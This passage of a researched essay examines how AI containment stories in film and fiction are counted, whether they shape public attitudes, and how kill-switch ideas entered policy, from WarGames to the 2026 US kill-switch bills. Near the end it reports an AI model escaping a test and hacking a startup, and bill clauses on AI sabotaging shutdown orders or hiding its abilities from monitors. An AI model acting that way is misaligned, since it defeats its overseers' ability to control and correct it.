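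For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) gathered 565 pages of IMDb synopses for 113 films. Software sorted passages with similar words into six groups, which the researchers then named. The largest, "antagonist", made up 27% of the passages that the software could classify. This is a share of the text, not of films with a hostile AI. The group's typical words include "door", "grab", "shoot" and "gun", so it seems to capture action scenes, many from the *Terminator* films.

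The program put some of the best-known films about confined computers in other groups. Passages from *2001*, *Colossus* and *WarGames* are typical of a small group called "institution", whose words include "computer", "president" and "Soviet". *Eagle Eye* is with the *Matrix* films in a group called "rule". Vocabulary doesn't reliably indicate how a story ends, since *Colossus* and *WarGames* share a subject but have opposite endings.

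Most robots in films also look like people. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises exaggerated claims about AI, cites a study by Saffari and colleagues of 108 robots in 134 science fiction films chosen by IMDb rating. Of those robots, 74 were humanoid. Because the study looked for robots, it somewhat overstates how often film AIs have bodies. Still, the usual film AI is probably not a machine in a room, and destroying such a machine is probably a minority ending even among films in which people beat a dangerous AI.

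### Missing films, novels and games

Famous films dominate many of these samples. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) uses nine films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each. Peiro and colleagues tried to find every film about AI and found 113 from all decades, though IMDb lists 186 feature films under "artificial intelligence" from 2014 to 2024 alone. Relying on famous films could bias the results in either direction, since a bleak ending may make a film memorable or keep audiences away. Low-budget imitations of a hit are probably the most likely to repeat a stock plot and the least likely to get many votes.

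Sequels also distort the numbers. Ten of the 113 films are from *Star Wars* and six are from *Terminator*, so these two franchises account for about one film in seven. Counting each franchise once would fix that, but it would hide the difference between *Terminator 2*, in which the heroes seem to have prevented a nuclear war, and *Terminator 3*, in which the war happens anyway.

Peiro and colleagues' list has several Japanese films but none from India, where cinemas sold 1.56 billion tickets in 2019. It therefore leaves out *Enthiran* (2010), a Tamil hit about a robot that kills many people after a villain tampers with it. The robot's maker regains control of it, and it takes itself apart after a court orders it dismantled, which makes the ending quite unlike Mulder's race to the control room.

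Osawa and colleagues use a sample that is better balanced between two countries, with 55 works from Japan and 52 from the United States. But they didn't code endings, so their data can't show whether Japanese stories end with the machine's destruction less often than American ones. They also warn that their results may reflect a Japanese cultural background.

Their count is the only one of these that consists mostly of novels (93 of the 115 works). It can't show how common any plot is, because when several AIs were alike, the selectors tried to keep only the original. That makes sense for a survey of ideas, but Asimov's "hundred-times-told tale" might count only once. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* describes a study that also covers animation and games. It examines the roles AI plays, from simple tool to equal partner, and proposes a theory of how people and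 AI might live together.

Television and web fiction get even less attention. A count limited to films will miss "Ghost in the Machine", "The War Machines", SCP-079 and all the computers that Captain Kirk destroyed by arguing with them. The plot may well be most common on television, since a series needs many self-contained stories and a computer in one room is cheap to film.

Another problem is that Stat Significant and Peiro et al. both relied on written summaries of films, which usually record who dies but may not mention where the machine was or whether it could leave.

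### How to count containment stories

*A dataset for AI superintelligence stories and other media*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the idea of collecting basic data on AI fiction. It mentions that the research group AI Impacts has an incomplete list, which sorts stories by what goes wrong. To show how common the containment ending is, someone would need to draw a random sample from long lists of films, television episodes, novels and games in several languages. Two people would then watch, read or play each work separately and answer the same questions:

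1. Where is the AI at the start, and what can it control from there?
2. Does it harm or threaten anyone?
3. Does a character destroy it, trap it or switch it off in a way that someone could reverse? Or does it destroy itself, change its mind, escape or win?
4. Who decides what to do with it, and does the story hint that it survived?

The first question would cause the most disagreement. VIKI's core, for example, is in one building, but its robots are all over the city. One workable rule is to call an AI confined if its mind runs in a single place, and to record separately how far its control extends. By that rule, VIKI, HAL and the COS are confined, and the Entity isn't until Grace traps it.

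About 400 stories would be enough for a rough answer. If 20% of them had the containment ending, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

The result would also depend on which stories the researchers compared. Suppose that 200 of the 400 had a dangerous AI, that 60 of those AIs were confined, and that a character destroyed 40 of the 60. The containment ending would then occur in 10% of all AI stories, 20% of those with a dangerous AI and 67% of those in which the dangerous AI was confined. Someone could accurately call the plot rare by using the first figure, or standard by using the last. Researchers could also weight each story by the size of its audience, because *2001* has reached far more people than most novels about computers.

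## Do these stories change what people think about controlling AI?

Even a perfect count of containment stories would show only what audiences could have seen. A story could affect them in at least four ways: it could make them more afraid of AI, make some futures easier to picture than others, change what they expect to happen, or make one remedy seem natural, such as going to the machine's room and switching it off.

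One effect can occur without the others. A viewer of "Ghost in the Machine" might feel no fear, find killer lifts silly, and still assume that someone in the building could stop a computer that got out of control. Another viewer might be frightened and have no idea what anyone should do. Researchers have mostly measured fear or general support for AI. They have paid the least attention to beliefs about remedies, although these have the most bearing on how people think AI should be controlled.

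### How a film might change someone's mind

The oldest explanation of how stories could change people's views is long exposure. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, argued from the late 1960s that heavy television viewers slowly come to see the world as television portrays it. He called this cultivation, and later researchers applied the idea to single genres. If it holds for science fiction, any single film has little effect, and the "hundred-times-told tale" that bored Asimov would influence people more than an original story.

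Absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation, could also matter because it leaves people little attention for questioning the story. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which the most absorbed people were more likely to form beliefs that fitted the story and to think well of its hero. In a containment story, the hero is usually the person who destroys the machine, so an absorbed viewer may also come to approve of destroying it.

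People also judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Many people can describe a film in which a computer kills somebody, but hardly anyone can describe a safety test that a computer passed.

Names from films also work as shorthand. Someone who says "like Skynet" doesn't have to explain who built the machine, why it turned on people or how it got its weapons. But the listener fills in these details from the film, including some that the speaker may not have meant.

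In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against reasoning from fictional examples in an essay called "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people often answered with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't think the stories were true, but they treated them as cases to learn from. Yudkowsky objected that a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes, whereas a storyteller has to choose one, and does so because it is good to watch. People who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have already singled out one of many possibilities without evidence for it. Correcting the film's obvious errors isn't enough, because people who start from a vivid example tend to adjust too little.

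This is sound advice about evidence, because HAL's murders don't make a real computer any more likely to murder someone. A story can still raise a possibility that people then check in other ways. And since the essay is an argument, it can't show how often people make the mistake.

Fiction has shaped what some people think about controlling AI. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about AI weapons in four countries. One French respondent treated the laws Asimov invented for his stories as real, writing, "There are regulations governing the world of robots: Isaac Asimov's three laws", and was distressed that the military lobby was ready to violate them.

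*The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People* reports a milder case. Researchers asked young people about using AI to point users of a mental health app towards help. One participant had "mixed feelings about AI probably because I saw the Mission Impossible movie", and described the film's AI, the Entity, as able to do a lot of good and a lot of damage. The participant recognised that the film was probably the source of these feelings but still had them, even though the Entity seizes nuclear arsenals and has very little in common with a program that suggests a helpline.

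### Does watching science fiction make people afraid?

Many people are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll of Americans from October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data reported that November, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. We can't tell from these figures whether people's concern came from films, news reports, scientists' warnings or conversations with chatbots.

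Other American surveys suggest that fiction is at most part of the explanation. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* compared trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat, media use and knowledge as explanations for 981 adults' opinions of AI, and found that trust was the strongest predictor. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more Americans started using AI tools. Respondents worried most about unintended consequences, which are a theme of many films but also a sensible thing to worry about. The researchers call for further work on whether media exposure causes such views.

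Two surveys from before ChatGPT asked people to describe AI in their own words. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots* (2019). Of the 622 who explained what AI was, a quarter mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Just 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 Americans in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *Terminator* or Skynet and ten who named HAL or *2001*. Some 13% described AI as a danger, for instance by saying it would take over, whether or not they mentioned a film. After the researchers allowed for other differences, people who mentioned science fiction were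 no more or less supportive of AI than anyone else.

Such counts may miss some of fiction's influence. In the American survey, 554 people gave answers about robots, and many of them had probably seen more robots in films than anywhere else. But only about one person in 200 thought first of HAL, one of the most famous contained AIs in fiction.

If science fiction films make people worry about AI, those who watch a lot of them should be more worried than those who don't. But people who are already worried may choose worrying films. People who like technology may also watch more science fiction, which could mask any worry the films cause. A survey taken at one time can't separate the films' effect from the attitudes viewers already had.

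Brewer and colleagues partly got around this by surveying 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. They measured support for AI by averaging answers to three questions, on developing it, funding research on it and banning it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Science fiction viewing in March didn't predict support in the autumn once they allowed for each person's support in March. The most frequent viewers shifted an estimated 0.06 points more than the least frequent, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference was larger for technology news, whose most frequent followers shifted about 0.3 points more in AI's favour than the least frequent.

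The researchers did find that science fiction viewing was related to changes in opinion in combination with other habits. It was associated with a more favourable change among people who followed technology news closely, and a less favourable one among people who often talked about technology. One reading is that people use news and conversation to interpret the films. However, these combinations explained less than 1% of the differences in later support. Six months is also a short time for an effect that is supposed to build up over years, and the opinions of someone who had watched robot films since childhood might have stopped changing long before March 2020.

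More recent work still hasn't settled whether stories change people's views. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, study how exposure to news and entertainment about AI is associated with people's views of artificial general intelligence, a broadly capable AI that could match people at most mental work. Such an association would also appear if people chose films that suited the views they already had.

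Asking people directly whether films influenced them doesn't settle the matter either. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people, and 113 said science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly. But the researchers had recruited them from online forums about science fiction and AI, and then from their own contacts, and 41 of them had doctorates. Most also expected AI to affect their lives positively, so if science fiction did influence them, it didn't generally make them pessimistic.

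Experiments avoid the problem of choice because the researchers decide who sees what. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that was added to the March 2020 survey. All 1,936 participants read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Participants also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly household robots, or menacing film AIs. The film pictures showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films.

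The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but the sentences made a small one. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. This is a standardized effect of 0.17, which means that a randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more supportive than one from the frightening group about 55% of the time. Neither group differed clearly from people who read no extra sentence.

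Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that words and pictures with similar meanings reinforced each other. The gap of nearly half a point probably overstates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups, each with roughly 120 people. The combination of words and pictures explained about 1% of the differences in opinion.

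A logo and two stills are also a poor substitute for a film. They have no plot, victim or hero, and someone who has never seen an *Avengers* film may not know that Ultron is dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that putting a picture of the Terminator next to a news story won't do much to change readers' views. It provides little evidence about the effect of watching a whole film, and even less about the effect of watching such films over a lifetime.

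### What students in Budapest could imagine

It may be more useful to look at what people can imagine than at what they fear. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied what people can imagine, whether or not they think it will happen. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT came out (October 2021 to April 2022) and the other 30 after (October 2024 to February 2025). None of the students was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

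The interviewers asked the students to describe a very negative future with AI and robots and a positive one, and told them not to worry about how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students really expected.

Students easily imagined negative futures, which they drew from films. They described uprisings, machine dictatorships, people with nothing left to do and people cut off from one another. Many thought first of *Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand instead of describing the future themselves. For example, when asked about a distant negative future, one student said, "Like the Matrix!"

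Few students could describe a good future in as much detail. They hoped AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but most said so briefly and in general terms. Most often, they imagined a life much like today's but easier, with machines that cook and clean or a house that obeys spoken commands. One student imagined everything working the way robot vacuum cleaners do. Hardly anyone took a good future from a film, and the few titles they mentioned included *Elysium* (2013), in which the rich live on a comfortable space station and everyone else lives on a ruined Earth.

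Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". They argue that the students wanted a better future but had no story to help them imagine it. Films had given them plots, turning points and characters for disaster, but nothing comparable for success. One student asked for positive stories to aim for, saying that otherwise people would keep adapting to whatever technology came along.

Fiction also reached students who avoided it. One who had never seen *The Terminator* said, "even I am influenced by it." Another had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of them had mentioned it.

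This is strong evidence that young people draw on films when they talk about AI going wrong, but weaker evidence that films cause the gap. Every student had grown up with these stories, so the study had no comparison group. Disaster may also be easier to describe than contentment on any subject, which would explain why writers prefer it too. People might well tell a better story about an imagined terrible holiday than a wonderful one, even without the influence of films. The study also covers a small group of educated young people in one city, and the researchers don't generalise from it statistically.

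The second wave suggests that the gap can change. Students in 2021 and 2022 had little experience of AI, and several didn't consider voice assistants real AI, so films were often their main source of ideas about it. By the end of 2024, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Many still found it hard to describe a distant future, because knowing what a chatbot does today is of limited help in predicting what AI will do in 2075.

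Several of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that vivid stories draw attention away from more immediate problems. One pointed out that a risk isn't the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter have a similar worry, because the dramatic dangers their students described lay in the far future, while problems such as biased algorithms had no comparable story.

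Evidence for such a distraction effect is thin. None of these studies measured whether thinking about Skynet makes people less interested in unfair hiring software. Cave and colleagues showed their British respondents eight short statements of the hopes and fears described in the Leverhulme Centre's survey of fiction. More people had heard that AI might replace humans in jobs and relationships (55%) than that it might make computers "more powerful than us" (44%), and more were concerned about being replaced (51% to 45%). So in 2019 the fear closest to a machine uprising was neither the best known nor the most worrying, and people can worry about both.

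### Do audiences know it's only a film?

In the British media researcher Jenny Kitzinger's research on biotechnology, most people did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what was likely to happen. In an earlier study she did with Emma Hughes, focus group members used fiction more to illustrate a point than as a source of facts. According to Vicsek and Pinter, Kitzinger holds that many people interpret science fiction in a sophisticated way, and that a frightening film doesn't necessarily turn them against a technology.

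The Budapest interviews support much of this. The students knew they were quoting films, and several explained that writers need conflict to hold an audience. Most thought the dramatic scenarios were unlikely and put them 100 to 200 years away. The futures they thought achievable were mostly mild, with robots helping around the house. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to how negative the films seemed.

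But people who know that a film is fiction still have to decide how much of it to believe. Only six of the 60 students said that science fiction was entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. The typical view was that the films contain some truth but exaggerate it. "I think they all have a little bit of truth in them," one student said, "but that they are terribly amplified." This is what Yudkowsky warned about, since the student starts with the film and then imagines something less extreme. Kitzinger's claim that people don't mistake *The Terminator* for a forecast is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that their thinking still starts from it.

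Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020. Most were optimistic about AI's future, and few thought that AI could feel emotion. Those who believed that entertainment shows AI realistically were more likely to see AIs as possible emotional partners or "apocalyptic robots" than to imagine them taking jobs or spying on people. The relationship was statistically significant, but it could run in either direction, since people who already expect killer robots may be more likely to find *The Terminator* realistic.

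Cave and colleagues' survey also gives a rough idea of what people expected before ChatGPT. About 30% thought AI was likely to become "more powerful than us", 16% thought it unlikely, and between 20% and 23% of each age group expected to feel the effects in their own lifetime. The researchers label this idea "uprising", after the stories, but their wording didn't mention a revolt, so someone could agree with it just because computers can beat people at chess.

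People's ideas about what AI is may be easier to change than the films' long history suggests. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions of AI on members of the public, and about a fifth of participants said afterwards that their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. If a short definition can do that, the idea of a machine becoming conscious may not be very firmly held, although the change might not last once people see another film about one.

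Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles a fictional plot. When an engineer says that a system might resist being shut down, some listeners will think of HAL and may stop listening. The researchers base this suggestion on their interviews and don't test it. It is worth testing because, if it is true, containment stories could make people too relaxed about AI as well as too frightened.

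### Does the ending suggest a remedy?

The best evidence on remedies concerns autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published an experiment in 2018 on whether fiction affects opposition to these weapons, and summarised it for Good Authority, a political science site. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the campaigners have accused them of using films to scare the public.

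The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. They also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

Neither change made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first, but only among the keenest fans. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, though their summary gives no figure. They conclude that most opposition comes from real doubts about the weapons. Only a few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their answers in their own words.

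An earlier survey by Carpenter found much the same about the label. Support for the campaign didn't change when she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of describing it neutrally.

The result for fans needs some caution. The researchers didn't assign people to watch films for years, so fans may differ from other people in many ways besides the films they've seen. The researchers did control the order of the questions, which makes that part of the result more convincing. But an effect that appears in a small group and not overall may be due to chance, so the experiment needs repeating. The evidence is stronger for the main result, that reminding most people of killer robot films doesn't make them want to restrict killer robots.

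Bode and colleagues asked about remedies more directly. In December 2022 and January 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed just over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. It asked whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether such technologies should be regulated, and then asked them to explain.

| Country | Respondents | Said popular culture had influenced their view of regulation | Answered "I don't know" when asked how |
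|---|---|---|---|
| India | 510 | 57% | 50% |
| United States | 511 | 51% | 42% |
| France | 508 | 39% | 58% |
| Japan | 508 | Not a majority: 51% were unsure | 76% |

Half or more of the Indian and American respondents reported an influence, but a large share in both countries couldn't say what it was. It is easy to tick "yes" when a survey has just described several stories and asked whether they matter. Most of those who supported regulation did not attribute their view to fiction, and Bode and colleagues decline to make a firm judgement on how much popular culture affects such views.

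A few respondents did draw a remedy from a story. One French respondent had watched *Real Humans*, the Swedish series on which *Humans* was based, and said it showed the need for laws to control abuses by both AI and people. An American thought that films let us imagine what might happen and prepare for it. When asked what the survey's list of stories had missed, more than a quarter of the Indian respondents named films or other works from popular culture. One of the most popular was *Enthiran*, which ends with a court ordering the robot's dismantling. These answers show that people can take from a story an argument for laws, and not only for a hero who destroys the AI, but they don't show that a particular ending makes a particular remedy more attractive.

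Many survey respondents, especially in the United States, also worried about people using AI for bad purposes or about machines malfunctioning, concerns that stay in the background of most containment stories. Destroying a single computer would do little to address either one. In all four countries, the story that respondents knew best and most often said had influenced them was about AI strengthening a country's military power. The uprising of a hostile superintelligence came second as an influence everywhere except Japan, where 34% said none of the stories had influenced them.

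Even these studies mostly measure support for regulating or banning a technology. They don't ask participants to choose between ways of handling a dangerous AI, such as switching it off, limiting what it can reach, testing it before release, keeping it under study or never building it. Bingaman and Brewer's team did ask about banning AI, but they averaged the answers with those to two other questions, on development and funding, so their results can't show whether a Terminator made a ban in particular more appealing.

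No published study seems to have tested whether watching a character destroy a contained AI changes people's views on controlling AI. The focus groups that Nader and colleagues held before their survey came fairly close. Students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Portal*, a 2007 video game in which the player destroys the computer that runs the laboratory where she is trapped. They then discussed whether it was justified to worry about apocalyptic scenarios. But the researchers used the clips to start a discussion and help them write better questions, and no comparison group watched something else.

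The experiments in which people switched off a begging robot had proper comparison groups, but they measured hesitation and pity, and nobody asked the volunteers afterwards what they thought about off-switches for AI in general. Psychologists have shown people whole films about humanoid robots and compared them with viewers of other films. The same method could test whether watching HAL's shutdown in 2001: A Space Odyssey changes what people think about controlling AI, but psychologists haven't yet done this.

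## Have the stories reached policy and law?

Historians can sometimes trace an idea from a film into a policy, because governments keep records of how they reach decisions. A policy's resemblance to a film is weak evidence of influence, since lawmakers can think of an off-switch without seeing one in a film. A politician who mentions Skynet may only be using a familiar name. A record of somebody acting because of a film is much better evidence, and one exists for *WarGames*.

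### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the film, the US military puts a computer in charge of launching its nuclear missiles after some officers fail to launch them in a drill. David Lightman, a teenager looking for new video games, connects to the computer by telephone and picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War. After he stops playing, the computer keeps going and tries to launch real missiles.

Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs President Ronald Reagan's response to the film from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, which MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* dates to 8 June, he met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the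 Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and described the plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". After several agencies produced memos and studies, Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), or NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. The directive put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting computers in government and business. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, didn't want a spy agency to have that job at home, and Congress passed his bill overriding the directive.

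Some of this might have happened without the film. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the directive, with a covering note from that September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and its draft added computers, which the note's writer considered a significant change. The timing fits Kaplan's account, but neither the note nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. The signed directive also gives a different reason for covering computers: new technology was making them hard to separate from telecommunications.

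Kaplan himself explains that Vessey could answer so quickly because a few specialists had worried about the problem for years. One was Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers. Ware had also advised the film's writers, who doubted that a teenager could dial into a military computer. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Reagan was therefore reacting to a warning Ware had given 16 years earlier, which few people in power had noticed until it appeared in a film.

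A House subcommittee also called for new federal guidance in a report of April 1984, which GAO, the auditing office that works for Congress, cited in its testimony on NSDD-145. The report may not have been a cause independent of *WarGames*, because the subcommittee had opened its hearings the previous September by playing a few minutes of the film. A House report on a computer crime bill in 1984 also described the film's automatic dialling as realistic.

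New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. It relies on Kaplan, so it adds little evidence, but the judgement seems fair because the film prompted Reagan to ask a question that led to a directive.

However, the directive dealt with only half of the film's plot. David's phone call is dangerous because the military has already given a computer control of its missiles. Some viewers noticed this at the time, and Click Americana's *WarGames movie* reprints a June 1983 newspaper review under the heading "what if a computer could push the button?" NSDD-145 is about keeping intruders away from information, so a computer that could start a war by itself would comply as long as nobody could hack into it. The government may have acted on hacking because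 it already employed people who knew how to work on it. The danger of giving a computer control of the weapons was addressed much later, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. There is no sign that either had *WarGames* in mind.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which introduces an AI called the Entity, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden had just issued an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. But White House officials had met the heads of leading AI companies that May, two months before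 the film came out, so the film can't have started their work on AI. At most, it may have made Biden more willing to sign the order.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted in 2017, asks the European Commission to propose laws on robots and AI. Its first recital, or statement of background, mentions Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's monster, the classical myth of Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robot.

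*A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (SCL, 2017) joked that it was unclear whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators. Yet the recital uses these stories to show that people have long dreamed of building intelligent machines, not that such machines are dangerous. The story of Pygmalion, whose statue comes to life and marries him, fits the first point better.

The resolution prints Asimov's laws in a footnote and applies them to the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". In Asimov's stories, the robots themselves have to obey the laws.

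The kill switch comes much later, in a model "licence" in the annex, which says designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as long as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. Designers should also protect privacy and make sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot. Most of the resolution is about ordinary matters, such as who pays when a robot injures somebody and whether its owner needs insurance. It calls for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times", but does not mention destroying one that escapes.

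The resolution shows that its drafters knew the old stories and thought they made a suitable opening. It doesn't connect the stories to the kill switch, which appears many pages later in a list of engineering advice. The resolution wasn't binding, so designers had no legal duty to follow that advice.

### Emergency stops without films

A simpler explanation for the kill switch is that it came from factory safety. When the Parliament voted, EU law already covered robots through the Machinery Directive and other safety rules, as The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* points out. The Machinery Directive required most machines to have an emergency stop, because people get their hands and clothes caught in machinery. Small motorboats also have kill switches, with a cord clipped to the driver that stops the engine if he falls overboard.

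Software can also have a kill switch for reasons unrelated to films. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Regulators were worried that a faulty program could lose a fortune or disrupt a market within minutes, a risk that doesn't depend on the program having motives.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, follows the same tradition. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Engineers have to consider the safe state because switching something off can itself be dangerous. A lift's emergency stop, for example, should hold the car in place and prevent a fall like the one in which the COS kills Lamana.

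American supporters of a kill switch have used similar arguments. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He argued that companies that can shut down their AI systems can release them sooner and sell them for riskier work.

Industrial safety explains these stop buttons well. Lawmakers were used to requiring them on dangerous equipment, and AI was new and might be dangerous too. It explains recent American bills less well, because some of them address the possibility that a machine will try to stop people from switching it off.

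### From "full shutdown" to destruction

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. The final version limited this requirement to models that the developer still controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June 2024 analysis of the bill by quoting current and former employees of AI companies, who warned, in terms that resemble a film plot, of systems escaping human control and possibly causing human extinction.

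Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require an off-switch.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act after a serious incident, such as ten deaths caused by an AI's unintended behaviour. A company that defied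 an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

A company under such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned, presumably so that investigators could study the model. The hero of a containment story, by contrast, tries to leave nothing behind. The bill also tells officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. One large gap is that, according to Lieu, the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

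The incidents covered by the bill include sabotage of a lawful order to shut an AI down, and an AI hiding its abilities or intentions from whoever is monitoring it. Factory safety can't explain these clauses, because factory machines don't deceive their operators. The clauses could describe HAL, but lawmakers had more recent examples. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked a startup. The hack probably didn't inspire the wording, because DW places it in the same week that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, and their text is dated 13 July, ten days before the introduction. The hack may have given them a good moment to announce a bill they had already written. The bill might also be hard to apply to a similar case, because it exempts incidents during structured testing.

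In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pursued a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay.

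The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the bill that most resembles a containment story. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar write in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that a new federal agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The agency would also oversee the removal of dangerous abilities from other AI systems, including the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

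Mulder destroys the COS after it has killed two people. This bill would have officials destroy a superintelligence whether or not it had hurt anyone, which is closer to the law in *Erewhon*. But Sanders and Casar compare their bill to nuclear weapons law, noting that its penalty of up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban is similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Governments already destroy banned weapons, so the idea need not have come from fiction. The bill closely resembles a containment story, but there is no evidence that the sponsors had one in mind.

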